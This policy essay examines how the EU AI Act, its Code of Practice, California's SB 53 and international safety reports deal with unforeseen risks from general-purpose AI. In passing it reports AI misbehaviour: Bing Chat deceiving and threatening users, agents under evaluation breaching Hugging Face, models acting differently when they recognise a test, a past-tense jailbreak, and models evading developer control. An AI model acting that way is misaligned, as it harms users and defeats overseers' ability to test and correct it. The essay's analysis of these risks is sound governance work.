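# How regulators and international reports handle unanticipated risks from general-purpose AI

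## Deciding whether to act before the evidence is in

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, for example, can draft a contract, write software, explain a blood test and keep a lonely person company. Over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025.

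For most products, a regulator can start from a list of hazards. A toaster can burn someone, shock them or start a fire, and a safety standard can address each of these. This is harder with general-purpose AI because nobody knows all the uses people will find for a model, and developers cannot always predict what a new model will do until they have trained it, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second *International AI Safety Report*. So governments have to decide what to do about unanticipated risks, meaning those missing from the lists in use and listed ones that appear in an unexpected form, place or size.

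### Three ways to be surprised

Some harms are missing from the list altogether. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) sorted the risks of general-purpose AI under thirteen headings, from fake content and cyber offence to copyright infringement. None was about how ordinary, friendly conversation with a chatbot might affect the user. Eighteen months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI linked sycophancy (the tendency of models to reinforce what a user already believes, true or not) to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. A sycophantic answer could fall under the heading for unreliable outputs, but someone working through that heading would have been looking for false medical or legal advice, and probably not for a chatbot that agreed too much.

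A listed harm can also arise outside the category it was listed under. The 2025 Report gave cyber offence its own heading under malicious use, as something that people do with AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concerns a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was still evaluating.

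Other harms, such as job losses, are widely recognized, but no one can say how large they will be. American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have seen a relative decline in employment of roughly 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI interprets the difference as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. If that is right, researchers will not find a single figure for AI's effect on employment that applies everywhere.

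More data will reduce uncertainty about the size of a known harm, and testing in more settings may show that it also occurs in new places. A kind of harm that nobody has identified is harder to deal with, because nobody is collecting data on it.

### Advice, law and a voluntary code

Governments and companies work with three documents that differ greatly in force. The *International AI Safety Report* is advisory. Governments requested it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations advise him. The writers have full discretion over its content, and in both editions they decline to recommend specific policies.

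The EU's AI Act legally binds providers, the companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. The EU's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and a provider can sign it to show that it complies with the Act. In the Report, "systemic risk" means a broad effect of widespread AI use on society, such as an effect on the labour market, but in the Act, as Bengio and colleagues note, it means a risk of large-scale harm from the models themselves.

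### The evidence dilemma

In the 2025 Report, Bengio called the problem of acting under these conditions the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities sometimes advance quickly and without warning, so policymakers will often have to weigh the benefits and risks of an advance before there is much scientific evidence about it. If they act early, their measures might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, society might be unprepared, and after a sudden leap in capabilities it might be too late to mitigate the risk.

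The 2025 Report faced this problem before its publication in January. After writing ended on 5 December 2024, OpenAI shared early results from a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. In a note at the front of the report, Bengio wrote that no information existed to confirm or rule out major new risks from o3.

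Bengio describes two kinds of scheme that may ease the dilemma. In the first, a company or government decides in advance on measures that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears. The second requires a developer to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. Without evidence either way, a model can be released under the first scheme but not the second.

Some companies set a trigger for stricter safeguards but apply them before showing that a model has met it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic committed to stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it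 could not rule out that the model had this ability, though it had not shown that it did. Several other developers did something similar that year for biological weapons.

Triggers and proof of safety before release are sensible ways to handle an identified harm of unknown size, but they do much less for a harm nobody has identified. A trigger has to refer to a capability that someone specified in advance. A safety case, the more formal version of proof before release, is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context, and its author has to decide which dangers to address. A developer can present good evidence that a model will not help anyone grow a pathogen, but it is hard to see what evidence would rule out harms no one has thought of.

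Twelve companies published or updated frameworks of this sort in 2025. Bengio and colleagues find that the frameworks differ in which risks they cover, where they set thresholds and what happens when a model reaches one. Before a model is released, no established mechanism exists for checking its developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

### Why the evidence is missing

The 2026 Report (Bengio et al.) attributes the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that only companies have. Slow institutions and competition between companies make things worse, and would continue to do so even if the evidence arrived.

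The scientific gap is clearest in testing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard benchmarks as the models that made fewer mistakes, so anyone relying on the benchmarks would have missed the change. Other researchers got past safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Models have also become more likely to recognise tests and behave differently in them, so reassuring results are harder to trust.

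A developer knows what data it used, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. It may also have a stronger model in-house than any the public can use. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an example of unanticipated behaviour from February 2023, when Microsoft launched its assistant Bing Chat and thousands of people noticed that it sometimes turned deceptive or aggressive and even threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them.

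The two causes need different remedies. Closing the scientific gap takes research of uncertain length. A legislature could reduce the information gap with a disclosure rule, and much of the argument over the dilemma is about this option.

The wording of the dilemma also changed between editions. In the 2025 edition, the danger of acting early was that measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. In the 2026 edition, it was that they might be ineffective "or even harmful" and that policymakers might entrench them. The danger of waiting changed from making mitigation impossible to leaving society vulnerable. These changes are small and perhaps not meant to be significant, but they make early action look slightly worse and delay slightly better.

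### Looking for risks, and finding none

Risk identification is the work of finding and describing risks before anyone estimates how likely or how bad they are, and the Code makes it a formal step for companies that sign. Bengio and colleagues provide a table of seven example methods:

- bug bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting vulnerabilities;
- consultation with experts, users and affected communities;
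- fishbone diagrams, which trace an incident back to its root causes;
- forecasting;
- risk taxonomies, which sort risks into categories;
- scenario planning, in which people develop plausible futures and ask how risks would arise in them;
- threat modelling, a structured way of mapping how a system could come to cause harm.

These methods differ in how well they identify new risks. A taxonomy lists known risks, so it is useful for checking that none has been forgotten. A fishbone diagram needs an incident to start from. Threat modelling, which Meta and Anthropic both use, can uncover new routes to a harm, though its users usually start with that harm in mind. Bounties, consultation and scenario planning seem to offer the best chance of finding new risks, mainly because they can involve people who did not write the list of known ones.

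The Report places red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, in the next stage, analysis and evaluation, although testers can also use open-ended red-teaming to look for new risks. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. Red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources. Results also vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they try and whether the model can use tools. A regulator therefore needs to know how the team tested the system before drawing conclusions from a report that found no risks.

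The 2026 Report is also narrower than its predecessor. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. It gives two reasons for this, that the evidence dilemma is most acute where the science is thinnest and that other bodies, including the UN panel, look at the broader concerns. That is a fair division of labour, but it is still a choice about which risks to list. The number of headings fell from thirteen to eight. One of the eight, "risks to human autonomy", is new and covers weakened critical thinking and the loneliness of some users of AI companion apps, so the second list includes part of what the first had missed. Dropping bias is harder to defend on the report's own terms, because Bengio reported in 2025 that new research had revealed subtler forms of it, making it an example of an old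 risk taking an unexpected form.

### The UN panel's version

On 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with Bengio as one of its two co-chairs, restated the dilemma in its preliminary report. Policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions, but by the time that evidence exists, it might be too late to make them. This version shifts the emphasis again by stating the risk of waiting explicitly and only implying the risk of acting early, through the need for evidence.

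The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and lists three lines of work. Evaluators can replace static question sets with tests in which a model has to carry out tasks. Researchers can study what goes on inside models and look there for hidden dangerous behaviour. Developers and authorities can keep monitoring models after release through usage data, incident reports and user reports. Monitoring after release is the most likely of the three to reveal a harm nobody anticipated, because it starts with what happened to people. The panel admits that developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy, and that people can run downloadable models without the developer seeing how they are used. It also finds little evidence on how well existing governance instruments work in practice.

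Like the Safety Report, the panel's report does not prescribe policy. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments at the launch "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). One can accept Bengio's statement without accepting Guterres's conclusion, because the lack of a guarantee is a reason to do something but does not determine what to do.

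### How much evidence should a rule need?

Casper and colleagues object to the way people use the dilemma. They argue that demands for "evidence-based" policy sound neutral but favour delay when the standard of evidence is high, because the existing evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, while subtler associations survive. There is also no record of an unprecedented harm until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had launched successfully nine times, which made it easier to discount the warnings before the tenth launch. Casper and colleagues also describe how industries called for more research to delay regulation in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

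Tobacco and oil companies had evidence of harm and withheld it. Their history therefore supports the case for disclosure better than the case for acting on a harm for which nobody, inside a company or out, has evidence yet.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning a use, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it, for example by making them register a model or document their tests. They grant that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it strengthens the case for process rules, because these produce the missing knowledge. They list fifteen goals, including model registration, independent risk assessment, monitoring after release, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the EU had met nine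 in full and five in part, while Britain and the United States had each fully met one, by having a government AI institute.

All fifteen are "risk-agnostic", meaning that none depends on a prior list of harms. This is probably the paper's most useful idea for handling unanticipated risks. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, applies whether or not anyone foresaw them. But a company that must write a risk assessment still decides which risks to assess, and will likely begin with the familiar ones.

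One objection is that the paperwork would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that large companies have already publicly committed to the most demanding items. This reply is weaker for small developers, who have made no such promises. Another objection is that disclosure leads to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

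Others fear rules that come too soon. When California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers quoted by Casper and colleagues, hold that estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI mean little because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. Some existing rules show how regulation can go wrong. They decide which requirements apply to a model by how much computing power went into training it. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the model is running, so a threshold based only on training may miss some of the models it was meant to cover. A legislature that had written such a threshold into law would need years to change it.

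The camps disagree less than they seem to. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, in a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise at length, ask for a high standard of evidence where a policy is "highly committal". A reporting duty hardly fits that description. The remaining dispute is over bans and limits on release, and it depends mainly on whether a severe harm would give warning first. If smaller incidents usually come before a large one, waiting does little harm and a regulator can learn from each. Otherwise, the regulator gets the evidence only when the severe harm occurs.

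Another response to the dilemma is to rely less on predicting harms and more on societal resilience, which Bengio and colleagues describe as measures that help a society absorb a shock and recover from it. Examples include stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content and institutions able to respond to new threats. Some of these measures help even with harms that nobody predicted. Good backups, for instance, help a hospital in any cyberattack, whoever or whatever is behind it. Other measures, such as a detector of fake images, address only a specific harm. The argument for resilience is weakest for the largest catastrophes, because people may not be able to recover from them.

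### Rules that produce evidence

California's approach combines elements of both positions. After the veto, Newsom asked three scholars to lead a study, which Bommasani and colleagues delivered in June 2025. Bommasani, who also worked on the 2024 article, was one of the two lead writers. They quote the evidence dilemma from the 2025 Report in full and propose what they call evidence-generating policy. Developers would publish information about their systems, including how they test them. Outside researchers would get access to models and legal protection for examining them, and whistleblowers would be protected too. An adverse event reporting system would collect reports of harm after release, on the assumption that even a perfectly designed safety policy will not prevent everything. Existing regulators could then deal with much of what is reported, without new AI-specific law.

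They also argue for moving early, citing the history of the internet as evidence that first design choices tend to persist, both in a technology and in the rules around it. But a poor early rule will persist too. Rules that mainly produce information therefore seem safer, because they give a government the means to notice its own mistakes.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that when a harm is too large to wait for, evidence should also include modelling, simulation and comparison with past cases. They write that nobody had to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm. Predictions about AI have a weaker basis. Physicists had a well-tested theory to calculate from, whereas Bommasani and colleagues describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and its evaluation as lacking rigour. A simulation of an AI disaster depends much more than a nuclear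 calculation does on what its designers thought to include, and it will leave out any harm that nobody has named.

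## Deciding whether a new risk falls under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" rather than listing the dangers that makers of the most advanced models must guard against, so a harm that nobody has named can still fall under the Act if it fits the definition. Under the wording in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, on public health, safety or security, or on society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model to the companies that build on it and to their customers.

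*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition. It reworded one other definition in Article 3 and added two on company size. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it changed only how the European Commission assesses codes of practice.

### What the conditions let in

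The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Since it names no particular ability, it can cover risks from a new ability at the frontier without an amendment. But a risk must be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, a condition that probably excludes more new risks than any other. It rules out risks that ordinary models pose too, and sycophancy is a likely example. A model well behind the frontier can also agree with a user's delusions, so a provider could argue that the resulting deaths do not come from high-impact capabilities.

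The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities shifts over time. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) calls it recursive because it measures models against what the best models can already do. Suppose only the leading models can help someone grow a pathogen this year, but much cheaper ones can in two years. The danger will have grown, yet on a literal reading it will no longer be specific to the most advanced models. A regulator would presumably resist that reading.

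The condition about the EU market depends more on a risk's size than on its kind, because "society as a whole" is broad enough to cover almost any large harm. A risk can meet the condition through either the models' reach or their negative effects, and the foreseeability requirement applies only to the effects. One could therefore argue that a risk from a very widely used model qualifies through reach alone, even if it was unforeseeable. But the Act defines "risk" as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so someone still has to describe the harm well enough to estimate both.

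A flaw can qualify before any product has inherited it, because the risk only has to be capable of spreading through the value chain. An accident confined to one laboratory might not qualify. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. This exclusion matters for cases like the Hugging Face breach, in which the agents were still under evaluation. Providers of covered models must assess risks from development as well as from use, but this duty doesn't seem to apply to a model that never reaches the market.

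Carey finds another gap in how the Act treats products built on a model. The model's provider has the duties on systemic risk, while the product's maker has few duties unless the product counts as high-risk under separate rules. If a danger appears only when a product combines the model with other software, the provider has the duty to assess it but may be poorly placed to see it.

### Harms that nobody could foresee

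Because the Act refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, a harm nobody foresaw can qualify once it has happened. Until then, its effects count only if they are reasonably foreseeable, a phrase the Act does not define. The Act does define "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but that definition refers to "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", so it does little to clarify the phrase.

Lawyers usually take "reasonably" in "reasonably foreseeable" to refer to what a competent person in the same position would have foreseen. If courts read the Act that way, a company could not reduce its duties by not looking for problems, because a harm that an ordinary search would have found would still count as foreseeable. The standard would also rise as testing improves and as one company's accidents alert others to the risk. After Bing Chat threatened its users in 2023, for example, no provider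 could plausibly call a threatening chatbot unforeseeable.

Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter accept more demanding terms. In the preamble, reproduced in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recognise that the precautionary principle is important where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. They also agree that identifying risks should involve extrapolating from current adoption rates and research trends. A harm that would appear only with ten times as many users could therefore be foreseeable today.

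Whether a harm was foreseeable depends a lot on how precisely one describes it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its offices. The first attempt lost money, and a later one with better models and oversight went much better. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Nobody could have predicted that it would order fish, but anyone could have predicted that an agent that did well in one office might do badly in another, where people would try to trick it. A provider defending itself will describe the harm narrowly, while a regulator will describe it broadly. The Act does not say which description to use, a difficulty courts have long faced in negligence cases.

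Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act is based on an unstated assumption that a model's risks stay fairly stable after release. That assumption is less reliable for agents because they act over long periods, use outside tools and adapt their behaviour as they go. Six months after release, a provider may be able to foresee risks that it could not have foreseen on the day of release, so foreseeability needs to be checked more than once.

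Even a broad description will miss some harms. A provider that doesn't anticipate such a harm before it first occurs probably hasn't breached a duty to assess it. That seems fair, since a company couldn't act on a duty to prevent something unknowable. After the first cases, the effects are actual and further cases are foreseeable for every provider, not just the one whose model caused them. This works tolerably well for harms that start small, although it doesn't help the first victims. For a harm that is large from the start, the definition has the same weakness as waiting for evidence does in the evidence dilemma.

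### Biological weapons and lost jobs

The *International AI Safety Report* uses "systemic risk" to mean a broad effect of AI use on society, which gives almost the opposite results from the Act's definition. The Report puts biological weapons under malicious use rather than systemic risk, because somebody has to set out to make one. Under the Act, they are close to a textbook case of systemic risk, because only very capable models can give the expert help that causes concern, people have warned of it for years, and a single model could give that help to anyone with access. They also fall within one of the four risks that every signatory to the Code's safety chapter must assess.

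Effects on the labour market are a standard systemic risk in the Report's sense. They also meet most of the Act's conditions, since they are foreseeable, potentially very large, and able to spread through thousands of products. But they probably aren't specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Act also requires. An employer can replace a junior copywriter with a fairly old model, and much of the effect on jobs would come from many such decisions. The case for including job losses would be stronger if frontier agents began doing whole jobs that earlier models could not. A European provider therefore cannot infer its legal duties solely from evidence in the Report that a "systemic risk" is growing.

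### Which models count

The duties apply only to models that the Act classifies as having systemic risk. Article 51, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* from the consolidated text of July 2026, sets out two ways a model can be classified as such. A model qualifies if technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations) in total. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

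Annex XIII gives the criteria for designation. By Carey's account they include:

- the number of parameters, meaning the values a model learns in training;
- the size and quality of the training data;
- the computing power used in training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- autonomy and scalability;
- reach in the EU, with 10,000 registered business users as a benchmark;
- the number of registered end-users.

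Carey complains that the Act does not explain how to weigh these against each other.

Designation matters for new risks because they can appear in smaller models. Carey gives the example of a model below the threshold that is built into critical infrastructure. The Commission can designate a model for its impact, but a systemic risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider of a model designated mainly for its popularity could therefore argue that few of the model's risks meet the definition.

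The threshold may also catch too many models. Carey puts the number of models above it in 2025 at about 25. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes alongside the Code's safety chapter, the independent experts who chaired the chapter's drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They reasoned that the definition centers on risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. The threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but they cited estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years.

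The chairs want the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than computing power, and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. A provider can already argue that its model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The chairs also want the Commission to announce that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier. Their reading fits the text, and it would let a small regulator concentrate on the companies most likely to produce something new. But it would exempt older models that still have many users, and some harms, perhaps including sycophancy, become visible only when very many people use a model.

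The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. Article 51 requires the Commission to do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and recital 111 says thresholds should be strong predictors of capabilities and systemic risk. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text. The Commission can use this power to change which models the threshold covers, but not the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).

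### Sources of risk and the examples in recital 110

Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to protect the model against theft and tampering, report serious incidents, and evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing. The provider must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources".

The Act's mention of sources may be its most useful part for unanticipated risks, because a provider can study a source of danger without knowing what harm it will cause. If a model deceives testers, for instance, the provider can work on the deception before anyone knows whom it would hurt. *Recital 110*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, mentions possible sources such as a model's autonomy, its access to tools, new combinations of text, sound and images, the way a company releases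 it, and how easily users can remove its safeguards. A reluctant provider could still argue that the duty covers only sources of systemic risks, and that nobody has shown it a systemic risk.

The same recital gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, weapons development, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, harmful bias, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The list is explicitly open, because systemic risks "include, but are not limited to" the opening examples, and the later ones are those that international approaches have identified "so far".

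Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own, so resembling one of their examples is neither necessary nor sufficient for a new risk to be covered. The examples include bias and disinformation, which weak models also produce, so under Article 3(65) these should count only where they depend on advanced capabilities.

### California's closed definition

California took a different approach in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed after receiving the report by Bommasani and colleagues. The law concerns "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

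- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

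Labour-market effects are clearly outside this definition. So are deaths linked to sycophancy, which is not on the list and harms people one at a time. Evading control is the most open-ended item on the list, since a model that has escaped its developer's control could do damage in ways nobody predicted. To fall under the definition, that damage would still have to be foreseeable, sudden and very large.

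The closed list gives developers more certainty because they know which three kinds of conduct to examine. Its numerical thresholds add less certainty than they seem to, because they apply to a forecast, and no one can calculate whether a model is likely to contribute to 49 deaths or 51. Under the EU's definition, providers have to work out for themselves which risks count. Carey argues that this makes uncertainty a permanent part of the law and leaves much of the decision to the companies, which will tend to pick risks they can measure. Even with a broad definition, a new risk may go unaddressed if providers read the definition narrowly and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, does not challenge them.

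A closed list is slow to change. One example is the AI Act's list of banned practices in Article 5. The July 2026 amendments added AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, citing developments since the Act's adoption. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, 28 months after the Act entered into force. California's legislature would likewise have to pass a bill to add a fourth item to its list. The AI Office could treat a new harm as a systemic risk without a change to the law, but it would have to show that the harm is specific to the most advanced models.

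## Searching for unlisted risks before a model is released

The EU AI Act requires providers to assess systemic risks but does not explain how to look for them. The Code's Safety and Security Chapter, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets out a procedure. A company that signs the chapter may place a model on the market only after completing the procedure and finding the systemic risks acceptable. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported in July 2025 that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support for the Code, while Meta had said it would not sign.

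Measure 2.1 of the Code deals with identifying risks, and it has an open part and a fixed part. In the open part, the signatory lists the risks its model might pose, analyses them and decides which are systemic. The fixed part consists of four specified systemic risks that every signatory must assess, whatever the open search finds:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, meaning that a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to obtain;
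- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning that a model enables the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

A provider can identify a harm that isn't on this list only through the open part of the procedure. Suppose a provider is about to release a model that speaks in a natural voice and remembers months of conversation. Some of its staff suspect that millions of users will become emotionally dependent on the model and neglect their sleep, work and relationships. This hypothetical case shows where a new risk can drop out of the procedure.

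### Compiling the list

The signatory starts from five types of risk in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Almost any large harm fits under one of them. The appendix also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, the concentration of power and risks to public mental health. Because the list includes mental health, a provider that never considered emotional dependence would have some difficulty justifying the omission.

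When compiling the list, the signatory must consider information that is not tied to any one model. It must also consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses (cases where a serious incident could have happened but did not). It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Act's panel of independent scientists and any other initiatives the AI Office has endorsed.

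Measure 3.1 gives eight example methods for gathering the general information, and providers can choose among them. They include web searches, literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews, and surveys or consultations with ordinary people, including vulnerable groups. A provider that reads the technical literature but skips the surveys might find little evidence of dependence and leave it off the list. The risk is probably easiest to miss at this step, because it can be left out without anyone deciding to exclude it.

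The Code's recital on the precautionary principle, which calls for extrapolating from current adoption rates, helps a little. But it only guides how people interpret the measures and adds no further step, and it helps only with risks that someone has already thought of.

### Deciding what counts as systemic

The signatory next analyses the nature and sources of each risk on its list. Appendix 1.2 names three "essential characteristics", which are the Act's conditions for a systemic risk, and six "contributing" ones. A risk has a contributing characteristic if it grows with a model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, develops quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people to cause disproportionate harm.

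Emotional dependence clearly grows as a model reaches more people, and it might be hard to reverse. But it does not develop quickly or require a small group of attackers. Rapid onset and a small group of attackers are characteristics that fit an engineered pathogen much better than a slow change in how people live.

The essential characteristics matter more. One of them is that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which gives the provider its most defensible reason to drop the risk of dependence. People already form attachments to companion apps that run on much weaker models, so the provider could argue that dependence does not meet this condition. Staff who wanted to keep the risk could reply that a natural voice, a long memory and greater conversational skill produce deeper and more common dependence than older models could. That argument is reasonable but needs evidence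 comparing models, most of which the provider would have to collect.

Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (a model's tendencies) and 13 affordances and other circumstances, such as access to tools. Several apply to dependence, including the ability to persuade, the number of users and the vulnerability of the social environment. But the propensities do not include sycophancy or a tendency to encourage attachment. The appendix describes its lists as non-exhaustive, so a provider can add these, but it could work through all 37 entries without considering either one.

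Providers skip this stage for biological risk. They don't have to show that it meets the essential characteristics, and they can't drop it by arguing that it doesn't. A regulator might try to treat dependence the same way by classifying it as harmful manipulation. This could work if a company had tuned its chatbot to keep lonely users talking. It would be much harder if people had simply grown attached to a pleasant product, because the Code's definition of harmful manipulation refers to "strategic distortion" and "targeting".

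### What happens to a risk that gets through

If the provider does identify dependence as a systemic risk, Measure 2.2 requires it to develop scenarios showing how the harm might come about. One might describe an isolated teenager who talks to the model for five hours a day, stops seeing friends and becomes distraught when the company retires that version. The Code requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail, so a provider could write a single scenario with little detail. The European Commission's earlier *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had required at least one scenario per risk, including the pathway to harm and its sources.

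The Code requires scenarios only for risks that a signatory has already identified. These scenarios help a signatory understand dependence once it has identified that risk, but do little to help it identify the risk in the first place.

The provider then gathers more information, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm is. Under Measure 4.1, it also needs criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. For biological risk, these must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier the model has not reached. For a risk outside the specified four, the provider may use other "appropriate" criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

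This flexibility is reasonable because dependence is not a capability, and it varies with the user as much as with the model. But loose criteria are easier to meet. A provider might decide the risk is acceptable as long as the chatbot reminds people to take breaks, whether or not the reminders work. The provider would have to justify this choice to the AI Office, which could reject the reasoning.

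For each risk that has tiers, the signatory must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. If dependence has no tiers, the signatory need not make this forecast, although it would be especially useful for a harm that builds up slowly. CSET points out that even for the specified risks, providers choose what level of risk is acceptable. But they have to choose it in advance, which makes it harder to change the level just before a release.

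Finally, the provider describes its work in the Model Report it gives the AI Office. Measure 7.3 requires the report to describe how the provider searched for risks under the five broad types, state its assumptions about how people will use the model, and justify the systemic risks it found. The measure does not expressly require a list of the risks the provider considered and rejected, so a provider that rejected dependence could leave it out and still appear to have searched thoroughly. The provider must keep a record of key decisions in case the AI Office asks for it, but the Office would need some reason to ask.

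Outsiders will usually see less because the Code requires companies to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, a limit that CSET criticises. A psychologist who would have noticed the omission may therefore never get the chance. Requiring signatories to list each rejected risk with a short reason would add little work and make omissions much easier to spot.

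### Testing without a target

Measure 3.2 requires signatories to include open-ended testing in their tests, looking for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This could sometimes find unlisted risks, but the duty applies only to each systemic risk that the signatory has already identified, and the stated purpose is to understand that risk better. For example, a team testing for cyber offence has to look for surprising ways in which the model might help an attacker, but a signatory doesn't have to run an open-ended test for dependence unless it has already identified dependence as a systemic risk.

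Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose an earlier and broader search in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Developers and outside testers would attack the model without limiting themselves to predefined risk categories. They would need relevant expertise, enough time and access, and a systematic method for exploring the model. Developers would commit not to suppress what outsiders found. If testers found something that looked serious, the developer would examine it in stages and carry out a new risk analysis if the problem was confirmed.

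The example that Campos and colleagues give is less radical than the proposal because it involves a new route to a listed harm. A developer might assume that a model can help with biological weapons only through knowledge it picked up in training, but a model that can read very long documents could instead learn what it needs from material that a user supplies. This is an important discovery, though open-ended testing under Measure 3.2 might well find it too. The proposal would add most where the harm itself is new.

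Campos and colleagues would also reverse the burden of proof for known risks. A developer would start with the risks in the research literature and could exclude one only if scientists agreed that it was negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Under the Code, a risk outside the specified four is excluded until the provider concludes that it has all three essential characteristics. Emotional dependence would be much more likely to be included under their rule, since scientists are unlikely to agree that it is negligible. The drawback is that a developer might have to assess dozens of risks, many of them unlikely, and would have less time for each.

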